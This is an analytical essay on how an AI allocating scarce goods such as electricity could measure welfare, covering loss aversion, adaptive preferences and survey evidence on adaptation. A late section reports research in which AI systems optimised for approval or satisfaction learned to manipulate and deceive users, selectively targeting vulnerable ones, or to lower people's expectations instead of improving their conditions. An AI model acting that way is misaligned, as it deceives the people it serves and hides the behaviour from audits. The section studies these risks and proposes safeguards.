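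The same review includes contrary evidence from an influential 2006 study by Kermer and colleagues, which found that people avoid losses because they overestimate how much losing will hurt. Reck and Seibold think the more recent evidence favours the view that the pain is real. Both findings can be true, because a loss can hurt, but less than people expected. O'Donoghue and Sprenger describe one possible cause, projection bias, in which people underestimate how much their reference point will move. Someone who would adapt to a smaller flat within a month might pay a great deal to avoid moving there because they expect the disappointment to last for years. The right welfare weight on the loss would then be above zero but well below the weight that explains their choice.

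Whether an outcome gets the extra weight can change easily, which is a more awkward problem for anyone who wants to count that weight. O'Donoghue and Sprenger note that fairly innocuous changes in an experiment's procedure can lead people to recode gains as losses. In Dean's example of how much the timing of news can matter, a person with λ = 2.5 faces two coin flips, each of which wins $200 or loses $100. If the person hears each result separately, the pair has an expected value of 400/4 + (200 − 250)/2 − 500/4 = −50. (Dean's slide prints −200, but its terms add up to −50.) If the person hears only the combined result, the value is +25, even though the money is the same.

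A preference this sensitive to reporting isn't necessarily a mistake, because bad news may hurt more when it comes in pieces. Evidence from experienced people doesn't settle the question. Dean mentions early work by the economist John List suggesting that experienced traders lose their attachment to what they own, but also lists later signs of loss aversion among professional golfers and marathon runners. Loss aversion that persists despite practice could be either a stable preference or a mistake people keep making.

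The answer depends largely on what welfare is. A hedonist should count the pain of a loss only for as long as it lasts. A desire theorist will ask whether people still want to avoid the loss once they understand how they will react to it. On an objective-list theory, disappointment may matter a little, but the usual lists don't include missed expectations. None of these theories supports using λ from a choice experiment directly as a moral weight.

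Some of what looks like loss aversion is ordinary disruption. A blackout is more disruptive in homes that cook with electricity, and that difference belongs in *u*, the ordinary utility of electricity. It counts even if the extra weight on losses is entirely a mistake. An AI that saw North's residents objecting strongly to a cut would need to find out how much of the objection comes from disruption, such as being unable to cook, and how much comes from comparing the cut with the supply they had before.

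### Retirement in Germany

The economists Daniel Reck and Arthur Seibold have asked which policy conclusions hold whether or not these losses are real losses of welfare. In the published version of their paper (2026), they separate a policy's direct effects, which change how people feel about their situation while their behaviour stays the same, from its behavioural effects, which come from people changing what they do.

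They write a person's welfare as consumption utility plus π times gain-loss utility. Setting π = 1 means that gains and losses count as part of welfare, and π = 0 means that they only distort choices. If *v* is gain-loss utility, *x* the amount of a good someone consumes and *r* the reference point, then Reck and Seibold (2025) give the effect on welfare of raising the reference point slightly as

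−(1 − π) × *vₓ* × *xᵣ* + π × *vᵣ*

The first term is the behavioural effect. It multiplies how strongly gain-loss feelings push the person to consume more (*vₓ*) by how much consumption changes when the reference point rises (*xᵣ*). It disappears when π = 1, because a person who is already choosing well gains nothing from a small change in behaviour. The second term is the direct effect, where *vᵣ* is the change in the feelings themselves. It disappears when π = 0, because the feelings then don't count. (The formula needs adjusting for people who consume exactly at the reference point.)

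Under fairly mild assumptions, changing an individual's reference point affects their own welfare in the same direction whether or not loss aversion is a bias. In the simplest model of loss aversion, a high reference point makes people consume too much of a good if loss aversion is a bias, and makes them feel deprived if it isn't, so lowering the reference point helps either way. Lowering the good's price is different, because it encourages people to consume more, which may or may not be a mistake.

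Reck and Seibold's test case is Germany's normal retirement age, which was 65 for the workers they studied. Official letters present it as the normal time to stop work. Reck and Seibold used administrative records for everyone born in 1946 who claimed a public pension. Workers were about thirty times more likely to retire in the month they reached the normal age than they would have been if retirements followed a smooth pattern across ages, even though the pension rules gave them a financial reason to wait. Working past 65 apparently feels to them like losing leisure they were due. Raising the age to 66 lowers the reference point for leisure, because people come to expect a shorter retirement.

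They simulated this reform and compared it with raising the pension bonus for each year of work after the normal retirement age from 6 to 10.44 percent. Both reforms delay the average retirement by about four and a half months. The figures below are present values at age 65, in euros per worker.

| Reform and whose welfare | Losses don't count (π = 0) | Losses count (π = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal age to 66, workers and pension system together | +7,638 | +8,749 |
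| Normal age to 66 with the linked benefit cut, workers only | −2,379 | −1,268 |
| Larger bonus, workers and pension system together | +8,219 | −523 |

The retirement-age reform looks good whether or not felt losses count as losses of welfare, but for different reasons. If they don't count (π = 0), workers who had been retiring too early earn more, and the pension system saves money. If they do count (π = 1), working past 65 adds 6,835 euros of felt loss, but moving the reference point removes 7,946 euros. The larger bonus doesn't move the reference point. It pushes people further past an age they still regard as normal, and the extra felt loss of 8,743 euros cancels the benefit. The best size for the bonus is 20.4 percent a year if felt losses don't count and 7.8 percent if they do.

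The second row of the table matters as much as the first. In practice, Germany ties the retirement age to the level of benefits, so raising the retirement age cuts benefits for people who retire early. Total welfare rises by the same amount as in the first row, but the pension system gains more than that amount and the average worker is worse off, whatever one thinks about loss aversion.

The result is also less robust if workers mind falling short on income as well as leisure. Some may stay until 65 because retiring earlier would leave them with less money than they think normal. Reck and Seibold estimate from the shape of the retirement figures that these workers make up about 13 percent of the cluster at 65. The total gain then stays at 7,630 euros with π = 0 but falls to 2,713 with π = 1. If their share were above 18 percent, the reform would do harm with π = 1, while with π = 0 it would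 still do good up to a share of about 40 percent. So the two answers, which agree for each individual and a small change, can disagree for a whole population whose members are on different sides of the reference point.

Reck and Seibold narrowed their claims as they revised the paper. In the 2021 draft, they wrote that lowering reference points "generally improves welfare", apart from side effects on others and other biases. In the 2022 draft, they tied this result to a simple model of loss aversion. In the published abstract, they report gains only from "local increases" in the retirement age, meaning modest ones near the present level. The narrowing is justified because the simple model, taken literally, implies that the normal retirement age should be raised without limit. The journal's supplemental appendix has the same totals as in 2023. Where workers' share of the gain differs from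 the earlier draft, it is because the appendix leaves out the linked benefit cut.

The study offers limited guidance to an AI comparing populations, because it values everything in euros, counts a euro the same for every worker, and explicitly leaves questions of distribution for later. It also treats the reference point as something a government can move. If losses from that point count as losses of welfare, a welfare-maximising AI would have a reason to lower people's expectations.

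### What a group used to more could claim

South and East now both get 8 hours of power a day, but East had power all day until a storm. South's residents expect 8 hours, and East's still expect 24. An AI has one more hour a day to give to one of the districts.

If only consumption utility counts, the hour is worth about 1/8 to either district, and the AI has no reason to prefer one. If gains and losses count in full, with η = 1 and λ = 2 as before, the hour is a gain for South, worth about (1 + 1)/8, or 0.25. For East it reduces a loss and is worth about (1 + 2)/8, or 0.375, so East gets the hour. East would keep priority until it had one and a half times as many hours as South. If South had 4 hours a day and was used to them, the AI would favour East until East had 6.

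Giving more weight to the worse off strengthens this effect. With the same numbers, South's welfare is 2.08 and East's is ln(8) − 2 × ln(3), or −0.12, because East's residents feel they are far below where they should be. A prioritarian AI would treat East as much worse off than South, although homes in both districts have the same amount of electricity.

If East's residents really are more miserable at 8 hours, a purely welfarist AI must count their misery as much as any other. It cannot discount that misery on the grounds that people aren't entitled to more just because they used to have more, though many people will feel this way. But it can consider how long the extra misery lasts. If East's expectations take three months to fall to 8 hours, the extra weight applies only for those three months, which is a small part of a decision about where to build a power line that will last for decades.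 An AI should not measure the loss in the first week and multiply it by the life of the project. For a short outage, though, it seems right to count the shock.

### Does loss aversion differ enough between countries to matter?

If losses hurt more in some countries than in others, an AI might have a reason to weight them differently. Reck and Seibold cite a 2020 study by Ruggeri and colleagues as evidence of reference dependence in experiments around the world. That supports using the same kind of model in many places, but it doesn't provide a separate loss aversion parameter, λ, for each country that an AI could use as a weight.

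Even a precise λ for every country would not show which population's losses are worse, because λ compares a person's losses with the same person's gains. Suppose that, on some common scale, a given gain raises Ana's welfare by 1 and an equal loss lowers it by 2, while the same gain raises Ben's welfare by 2 and the same loss lowers it by 3. Ana's λ is 2 and Ben's is 1.5, yet the loss is worse for Ben. An AI that gave more weight to the losses of the population with the higher λ would wrongly favour people like Ana.

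Researchers may not even be able to infer the ratio from people's choices. Reck and Seibold prove that, in riskless choices, a model in which people enjoy gains and dislike losses can fit the same behaviour as one in which they only dislike losses. Researchers can infer only the combined quantity η(λ − 1) from these choices. A value of 1 could mean η = 1 and λ = 2, or η = 0.5 and λ = 3. If people in two countries behaved identically, a researcher who assumed a different η for each country would report different levels of loss aversion.

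Results from betting experiments are also hard to compare across countries because $100 is a few hours' pay for some people and a month's income for others. Converting the sums into local purchasing power only partly fixes this. The experiments also don't measure whether the same loss lowers people's welfare more in one country than in another, on a scale that means the same thing in both. Researchers would have to show that to justify giving one country's losses more weight.

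## Can satisfaction be trusted when people have adapted to deprivation?

East's residents are unhappy with 8 hours of electricity a day because they used to have 24. People who have never had much, by contrast, may be content with very little, and an AI that measures welfare by satisfaction will conclude that they need nothing more. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person's limited options have shaped it. Many think that some adaptive preferences are a bad guide to policy, but they disagree about why. The reason matters because a loose argument against relying on these preferences would let outsiders overrule any poor person who says that life is going well.

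### The original critique

The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated the problem with a fable in his 1982 essay *Sour grapes*. A fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are too sour anyway. If welfare is getting what one wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does not reduce his welfare. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his preference is a strange reason for giving them to someone else. Elster thought this was a problem for every kind of utilitarianism, whether it judges acts or rules and whether it adds up welfare or averages it.

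According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster was concerned with preferences that change without the person's awareness, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. The fox in the fable deceives himself in this way. Elster did not object to deliberate change, which he called character planning, such as a fox cultivating a taste for sweeter, lower-hanging fruit.

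The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty in *The Standard of Living* (1985), which describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied. Sen accepts that this happiness is valuable but denies that it is enough to make the person's standard of living high. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), by the philosopher Jessica Begon, recounts one of his examples, a set of health reports from India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Only 2.5 percent of widows called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 percent of widowers. The widows had more malnutrition and related illness, but an AI that assigned clinics by reported health would have sent them to the widowers.

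The philosopher Martha Nussbaum used similar cases to argue against preference-based accounts of welfare. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) recounts Nussbaum's conversations with women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no electricity, teachers or bus service. They did not think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. Nussbaum reports that after a consciousness-raising programme they were far less content and were demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. Because their satisfaction fell, an AI that measured welfare by satisfaction would have counted the programme as a harm.

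Nussbaum concludes in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. In a book chapter with the same title, Nussbaum describes a wife who put up with her husband's abuse and did not yet see it as a violation of her rights. Nussbaum thinks policy should not give a preference for putting up with abuse the same role as a preference for defending one's own body.

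### The argument and the theories it affects

The critique can be written as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Deprivation can make people want less, or make them content with less.
2. If welfare consists only of contentment, or only of getting what one wants, then people whose wants shrink to fit their situation end up as well off as people whose situation improves to fit their wants.
3. A malnourished widow who is satisfied with her health is not as well off as a healthy widow who is satisfied with hers.
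4. So welfare does not consist only of contentment, or only of getting what one wants.

The first premise is empirical, and researchers can use surveys to measure how often and how completely people adapt. The third is a moral judgment, which a hedonist could reject by saying that a widow who feels no distress is doing fine. Few hedonists need to go that far, because malnutrition causes pain and exhaustion and shortens lives, all of which matter to hedonists. In most real cases, they can say instead that the health survey was a bad measure of how the widows felt.

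The argument from adaptation is strongest against desire theories that count whatever people now want or choose. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel gives adaptation as one of three reasons not to align an AI with revealed preferences, meaning those it infers from behaviour. He then considers informed preferences, which are roughly what people would want if they understood their situation better. These work fairly well for the women in Andhra Pradesh, who may have preferred clean water all along and just not known they could get it. Informed preferences are less helpful in the case of a wife who knows the law and still believes she deserves to be hit.

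An objective-list theory that includes nourishment avoids the argument, but its defenders have to say who writes the list.

Sen also points out that a person's ranking of two situations can stay the same while the satisfaction they get from both changes, which matters when comparing satisfaction scores. For example, as a woman in South adapts over five years, her ratings out of ten for two situations could both change while she still prefers the same one.

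| | With 8 hours of electricity | With 4 hours of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Before adapting | 4 | 2 |
| After adapting | 8 | 6 |

If her supply falls from 8 hours to 4 over the same period, her score rises from 4 to 6. An AI comparing the scores would infer that the cut did her good. Yet she preferred 8 hours at the start and still does, which the AI could have learned by asking her to choose. Sen sees nothing puzzling in someone still valuing a thing after learning to be happy without it. Asking people what they want is more reliable than asking how satisfied they are, but it can also mislead. Sen observes that desiring has a practical role in making people's aspirations viable, and someone with no prospect of 8 hours has little reason to keep wanting them.

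### Is adaptation itself the problem?

Nussbaum agrees with Elster that much adaptation is harmless or good. A child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird avoids a lifetime of frustration, and most adults are better off for no longer hoping to be the world's best opera singer. Dorsey (2018) goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, arguing that adaptation cannot be what makes the typical examples problematic. If they are problematic, some other norm must explain why.

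Two imaginary cases support him. Suppose two women say they don't mind being malnourished. One came to feel this way because food was scarce, and the other has felt this way since childhood for no particular reason. If an AI should worry about the first woman, it should worry just as much about the second, and its concern in both cases should be the malnutrition.

Begon's comparison of two people suggests, by contrast, that the history of a preference matters. A person who joins a religious order may want the same bare life as a woman in a patriarchal society who has never had any comforts. Most people would accept the first preference at face value but be suspicious of the second. Dorsey could answer that the relevant part of that history is that the first person knew of other lives and was free to choose them, and that this is a norm about freedom, not adaptation.

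Eftekhari (2020), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, replies that some adaptive preferences do contain a distinctive mistake. Suppose a woman choosing between two cars ranks fuel efficiency above a handsome interior because she has a long commute. Then the efficient car becomes unavailable. She can sensibly buy the other one. But if she now decides that fuel efficiency never mattered much, she has made an error, because her commute, which was her reason for valuing it, is as long as before. The fox makes the same error when he changes his mind about how the grapes taste.

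This account explains the fox well, but it applies less easily to the cases that matter most for comparing populations. The error is revising reasons one already had, and women who have known only a village without electricity may never have had any reasons to revise. Showing that someone reasoned badly also doesn't show how much they have lost. The commuter has made a mistake about cars, but she might be perfectly happy with the one she bought. Dorsey's conclusion is more useful for an AI that has to measure harm: the AI should find out what people lack and not treat contentment as suspicious in itself.

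### The objection from disability

An AI that discounts the satisfaction of people who lack something important may be wrong to discount it for some of them. Elizabeth Barnes raised this objection to Nussbaum in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), which is still a central text in the debate. On Begon's account of the argument, Nussbaum treats physical disability as the absence of a basic good such as bodily health. Preferring a disabled life would then mean preferring something worse, and disabled people's testimony would be dismissed as a way of coping with tragedy. Barnes thinks this is unjustified. She distrusts preferences that come from social wrongs, such as an abused spouse's wish to stay. But she regards disability as a fact about who a person is, like sex or sexuality, and we don't call a gay man's contentment with his sexuality adaptive merely because being gay makes his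 life harder.

Begon adds that Nussbaum's method seems circular. People with reliable preferences are supposed to agree on a list of central capabilities, the opportunities that any decent life requires. But if a preference is reliable only when it is for something on the list, then only people who already accept the list can help write it.

Her solution is to require that people have experienced a capability, rather than that they approve of it. A woman's view that earning her own living isn't important counts towards the list only if she has had the chance to do so. Begon thinks most disabled people pass this test. A deaf person has the use of their senses, since a dignified life doesn't require all five. Deaf people often lack education in sign language or access to meaningful work, but those are failures of schools and employers. Some conditions, such as chronic pain and severe paralysis,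 do remove a central capability. Begon would not let someone who has adapted to chronic pain veto everyone else's claim to be free of it, but she doubts that many people with such conditions want to.

One objection to the test is that it excludes many people in the poorest populations from deciding what counts as a decent life, because they have had the fewest opportunities. Begon responds that it does not exclude them from decisions about their own lives.

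### Flourishing or autonomy?

The philosophers Serene Khader and Rosa Terlazzo have each tried to identify which preferences are troubling without insulting the people who hold them. Khader calls a preference adaptive if it is incompatible with the person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and likely to disappear under better ones. She denies that such a preference shows a lack of agency. For example, a woman who goes hungry so that her children can eat may have chosen to do so after thinking carefully about a terrible situation.

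Terlazzo objects to defining adaptive preferences by an official view of the good life. She distinguishes two ways a government can respect people's convictions. It can let people live by them, as Nussbaum's approach does by giving people opportunities without forcing them to use them. It can also recognise those convictions as valuable, but not if it has already decided that they are defective. Terlazzo thinks this criticism applies to Khader as well as Nussbaum. In her own later account, a preference is not adaptive if the person has kept it after reflecting on genuinely valuable alternatives, whatever the preference is for.

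The two tests often agree, but they differ about a villager who has never had an alternative and would turn one down if offered. Khader would accept this villager's preference, because better conditions wouldn't change it. Terlazzo would want the villager to have the alternative first. The tests can also differ about harmless tastes. If someone loves the only kind of music they have ever heard, that doesn't threaten their flourishing, but a test based purely on autonomy gives less reason to leave the taste alone. One way to avoid both kinds of mistake is to discount a preference only if it is bad for the person and the person never had a real alternative.

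Terlazzo's test would be easier for an AI to apply honestly than Khader's. To apply Khader's, the AI must predict what people would want in conditions they have never experienced, and an AI that can say "they would agree if they knew better" can justify almost anything. A more practical approach, based on Terlazzo's test, would be to offer South the extra hours and see whether people turn them down.

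### What people want and what they are owed

Begon usefully separates two faults that the word "adaptive" covers, either of which a preference can have without the other. A preference is well-being adaptive if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, and justice adaptive if it is a poor guide to what the person, or anyone else, is entitled to.

| Example | Poor guide to the person's interests? | Poor guide to what is owed? |
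|---|---|---|
| A kidnap victim who has grown attached to the kidnapper | Yes | Yes |
| The fox who says the grapes are sour | Yes | No, since nobody owes him grapes |
| A widow who knowingly puts her children's food before her own | No | Yes |
| A prisoner who wants to be free | No | No |

The widow may care more about her children than about herself, or expect them to support her later. Given her options, she is right about what is best for her. That doesn't mean she should get less healthcare than a widower who has always had enough to eat. A ministry can believe everything she says about her own life and still give full weight to her malnutrition.

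An AI could apply the same distinction to South. If residents say they want their power in the evening rather than the morning, it should schedule it then, because they know their own lives. But if they say that 4 hours a day is enough, it should not treat this as a reason to give them only 4. In the dispute over the poisoned river, it may be sensible for poor villagers to accept a small payment when they expect nothing better. The AI can respect their decision to settle without concluding that clean water was worth little to them or that the offer was fair.

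Begon points out that the distinction disappears for welfarists, since they think a person's interests settle what she is entitled to. This is awkward for an AI with a purely welfarist objective, but such an AI can keep a version of the distinction. The widow's choice is good evidence about which of her options is best for her, but very little evidence about how well off she is. A prioritarian AI that measured her welfare partly by her health would still give her high priority.

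Begon's standard also depends partly on expectations. She thinks the list of central capabilities depends on what people can reasonably expect at a given time, rather than on what a deprived group expects. A person in the 16th century who was as malnourished as the widows might have had everything on the list for that time, so that person's contentment would not be justice adaptive, while the widows' would be.

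### An AI can succeed by lowering what people want

In the cases so far, people had adapted to poverty before anyone measured their satisfaction. An AI rewarded for satisfaction can also cause people to adapt. Suppose a storm cuts South's electricity supply from 8 hours to 4, and residents still expect 8. In the earlier model of felt losses, a resident's welfare falls from 2.08 to zero. Repairing the line would restore all of it. Persuading residents to expect only 4 hours would bring it back to 1.39, which is two-thirds of the improvement, without producing any electricity. If the AI's score counts only the gap between supply and expectations, persuasion scores as well as repair.

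Lowering expectations is not always wrong. If a repair will take a month, telling people so is honest and spares them some disappointment. But the AI receives the same reward whether it lowers expectations with an accurate forecast or with propaganda.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account of this problem. The standard model of an AI's decisions, a Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of actions and one fixed reward function. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and which the AI's actions can change. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ, so the same person can give an action a high score in one state and a low score in another.

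In the main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He becomes a conspiracy theorist if it shows them and goes back to normal if it stops. The table lists Bob's evaluation of each action.

| Bob's state | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations, each made in the state he is in at the time. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 20 and influencing him scores −100 + 100 = 0, so the AI leaves him alone. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and influencing him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over ten, the totals are 100 and 800. Any AI that plans more than two steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, though he strongly objects at the start. Carroll and colleagues also prove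 more generally that, when a change between two states is permanent, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the changed person would give higher average rewards in the long run than the original person ever could.

One could defend the AI by arguing that if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add up a person's evaluations over time and compare those of different selves. If normal Bob knew how the total was calculated, he could stop the AI by reporting −10,000 instead of −100, but conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his own number, and it isn't obvious which of them should set the scale.

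An AI that serves only the preferences people had at the start protects Bob if he starts out normal, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one and even bring him back if he drifts away. For a deprived population, being held to their early preferences is the worse danger. An AI that served the original preferences of the women in Andhra Pradesh would have had a reason to keep the consciousness-raising programme out of the village. Using the preferences people would have developed without the AI isn't much better, since without outside help people in a poor village might go on adapting to poverty.

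Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious objective lets the AI act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, this objective would have the AI do nothing. It also makes inaction the baseline again, with the problems already seen in driving a car or balancing a power grid.

A second example shows why no formula of this kind can be enough. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to until she has started, and then she is glad she did. The numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would let the AI nudge Diana but forbid it to influence Bob, yet a rule based only on the numbers must treat them alike. Nussbaum made a similar point about educational videos that an Indian women's organisation produced to widen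 women's sense of their options. Nobody would have called the videos progress if they had taught women to hide in the house all day. Distinguishing the two kinds of influence requires a view about what is good for people, which is the sort of further norm that Dorsey said must explain the original cases.

### Later evidence and proposals

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for approval. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. These models were seeking approval, not trying to make anyone want less, but an AI serving many regions could similarly lower expectations only where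 people were easiest to persuade. An audit of its average behaviour might miss this.

The problem can also compound across a population. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the work on single users to whole societies and cites research on recommender systems whose recommendations contaminate their later training data. This feedback makes users more alike and serves them worse. If an AI persuades South to expect 4 hours, the next survey will record that expectation, and a new model trained on the survey will start from 4 hours.

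*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference an AI has induced is not the same as flourishing, which the paper associates with commitments that people hold with good information, endorse on reflection and can still revise. This helps distinguish the honest forecast from the propaganda. If residents know that the line is broken and what North receives, they can start asking for more as soon as repairs are possible. They cannot easily do so if the AI has convinced them that 4 hours is natural.

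Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that designers should govern how an AI changes people's preferences over time, not just how well it satisfies them. In a later version, the AI pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits set by meta-preferences, or preferences about how one's own preferences may change. One limit is how far the AI may shift what someone wants or believes. This fills a gap in the work of Carroll and colleagues, who had said that their own model could express meta-preferences only indirectly. Such limits would protect Bob, who does not want to become a conspiracy theorist. They would do less for the person in Sen's example, whose upbringing may have taught them that wanting more is wrong, because deprivation can shape meta-preferences too.

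A simpler safeguard is to reward the AI for something it can't improve by talking to people, such as the hours of electricity it delivers or the share of children who are well nourished. It could still use surveys to learn when people want electricity and what they would do with it, but it would get no reward if their expectations fell.

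## How far do people adapt, and can their reports be compared across populations?

The case against trusting reported satisfaction starts from the testable claim that deprivation makes people content with less. Surveys show that people adapt to changes in their lives, but usually only partly. It is less clear whether a satisfaction score of 7 means the same thing in two different countries, or even for the same person two years apart.

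### A better house and a fading gain

The best evidence on how far very poor people adapt comes from a housing lottery. The charity TECHO builds prefabricated houses in Latin American slums, where a typical home has a dirt floor and walls of cardboard, tin or plastic. Each house is 18 square metres and has a raised floor, solid walls and a tin roof, but no kitchen, bathroom or running water. It costs under $1,000, of which the family pays a tenth. TECHO could not build for everyone, so it drew lots among 2,373 eligible households in 74 settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay.

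Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, compared the winners with households in the same settlements that lost the draw. TECHO built in two phases, so by the follow-up survey one group of winners had lived in their houses for an average of 16 months and the other for 24. This difference let the researchers test some psychologists' prediction that people would not adapt to improvements in basic needs such as shelter.

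| Outcome | Households that lost the draw | Added by the offer of a house, 16 months | Added by the offer of a house, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with quality of life | 53% | +20 points | +8 points |
| Satisfied with walls | 30% | +29 | +13 |
| Satisfied with roof | 32% | +29 | +17 |
| Satisfied with floor | 37% | +20 | +15 |
| Rooms with good walls | 35% | +20 | +14 |
| Rooms with good roofs | 43% | +17 | +15 |
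| Rooms with good floors | 44% | +18 | +17 |

By 24 months, 60 percent of the gain in satisfaction with life had disappeared. Most of the physical improvement remained, according to the interviewers' own inspections (the last three rows). The walls did lose some of their measured quality advantage, but less than a third of it, while satisfaction with them fell by more than half. There was no sign in income, assets or working hours that the families had become poorer.

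The lottery is strong evidence that the houses raised satisfaction. The evidence that the gain faded is weaker, because the lottery didn't decide how long families had lived in their houses. The 16-month and 24-month groups were different families in different settlements, although they gave similar answers before the programme. The 12-point drop in life satisfaction has a standard error of 5 points, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 22 points. With only two dates, nobody can tell whether satisfaction levelled off after 24 months or kept falling.

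The same survey is evidence against the idea that poor people are generally content with what they have. Before the programme, only 27 percent of the households were satisfied with their quality of life and 16 percent with their walls. Among those who lost the draw, satisfaction with life rose from about a quarter to 53 percent without any help from TECHO. Part of this rise is artificial, because many losing households in El Salvador did not answer the question and the researchers filled in 84 of the missing answers as "satisfied". Without those filled-in answers, the gain from a house is 26 percentage points at 16 months and about 10 at 24 months. An AI that had surveyed only the winners, before and after, would have credited the houses with all of the winners' increase in satisfaction.

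### Disability, and the poverty that panels miss

Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, can follow adaptation for longer. The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability* describes research by the psychologist Richard Lucas using data from Germany and Britain. He followed people in Germany for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and people in Britain for about three and a half years before and five after. Their happiness fell significantly in the first year of disability and then only partly recovered. People with more severe disabilities ended up less happy, and changes in work and income did not explain the results.

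In *Does happiness adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) used the same British survey and estimated the recovery at roughly 30 to 50 percent, depending on how severe the disability was. If becoming disabled lowered someone's score by 10 points, they would regain 3 to 5 of them. Oswald and Powdthavee call these figures illustrative and ask for research using other data.

Following the same people over time removes any fixed difference between cheerful and gloomy respondents, but it doesn't show why scores recover. Some people get better. *The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being* cites British research showing that only a small proportion of working-age people who become disabled stay disabled for long, so a researcher who kept counting the others as disabled would mistake returning health for adaptation. Panel data also can't separate the remaining loss caused by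 the condition itself from the loss caused by things like inaccessible workplaces, the distinction Barnes and Begon care about.

People adapt to some changes faster than others. Galiani and colleagues review German research in which people adapted completely to changes in income within four years, but also a German study covering 1992 to 2011 that found little adaptation among people who had fallen below the poverty line. The poverty study is observational, so whatever made people poor could also have kept them unhappy. Still, researchers looked for adaptation to poverty and mostly did not find it, so an AI would have little support for assuming that poor people soon stop minding poverty.

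None of these panels covers the case that most worried Sen and Nussbaum, lifelong deprivation. Measuring adaptation requires a score from before the change, and a woman who has never had electricity has no such score. The Germans who became poor remembered being better off, so their unhappiness shows little about people born poor, whose reference point may never have been higher.

### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

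People may also judge their lives against those of the people around them. In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), the economist Erzo Luttmer compared the happiness of 8,944 Americans in couples with average earnings where they lived. In interviews between 1987 and 1994, they had rated how things were from 1 ("very unhappy") to 7 ("very happy"). Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy.

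Luttmer considered whether living near rich people merely changes what someone means by "happy". He used a survey that followed people over time and included many measures of well-being and behaviour, and concluded that neither a changed definition nor the kind of people who choose rich areas explained the result. If he is right, neighbours' earnings affect how people feel, not just how they answer survey questions. But he did not assign neighbours at random, so some other feature of rich areas could still be responsible.

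The link between other people's incomes and well-being also depends on the size of the area. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) used American data from the polling company Gallup and found that well-being was higher where nearby incomes were higher, but lower where incomes across the wider metropolitan region were higher. This may be because rich neighbours help pay for better parks and schools, while higher incomes across a region mainly push up prices.

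In poorer countries, the link between having richer neighbours and being less satisfied with life is often weak or reversed. In Tanzania, Ferrer-i-Carbonell found that people with strong ties to their community were more satisfied with life if they had close neighbours who consumed more. The usual negative effect appeared only among people with weaker ties. Ferrer-i-Carbonell (2022) lists several possible reasons. Where formal credit is scarce, a richer neighbour can help in a bad year. A neighbour's wealth may also be a sign that one's own prospects are improving, and people may be glad when their neighbours do well. Survey data from Malawi also suggest that relative deprivation matters little to poor people and more to those who are better off.

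Cash-transfer experiments can test this more directly, because researchers control who gets richer. In western Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave 503 poor families either $404 or $1,525, according to a reanalysis of the trial (Haushofer 2019). It chose recipients by lottery within each village, so some equally poor neighbours got nothing. *The unbearable subjectiveness of wellbeing*, a post by the economist Berk Özler on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, summarises a 2015 analysis of those neighbours. Their life satisfaction fell further the more money others in the village received. A combined index of their psychological well-being also fell, though not significantly, and most of the effects faded with time. The neighbours' losses were larger than the recipients' gains, so Özler expected a comparison of whole villages would have shown no benefit. His own trial in Malawi found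 more psychological distress among girls who missed out on payments that others nearby received, and this also faded soon after the payments stopped.

A much larger trial in Kenya points in the other direction. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers in Kenya* (Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues, 2018) covers 653 villages. In 328 of them, GiveDirectly paid about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof. Ten months after the last payment, on average, recipients scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being than similar households in villages without payments. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, so this is a small gain.) Households in the paid villages that got nothing because they had better roofs scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than their counterparts in villages without payments. The same team later used a different comparison,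 which also counted poor households in untreated villages as non-recipients, and found no clear effect on non-recipients' psychological well-being.

The two Kenyan trials are less contradictory than they look. In the first, people who got nothing were as poor as the winners and had lost a lottery. In the second, they were better off than the recipients to begin with, the rule became widely known, and some of the money seems to have reached them, since their spending rose by about 7 percent (a result of borderline significance). Resentment at an arbitrary exclusion fits the results better than envy of richer neighbours, because envy should have caused harm in both trials and resentment mainly in the first. The housing lottery complicates this explanation, because satisfaction didn't fall on any measure among the families that lost.

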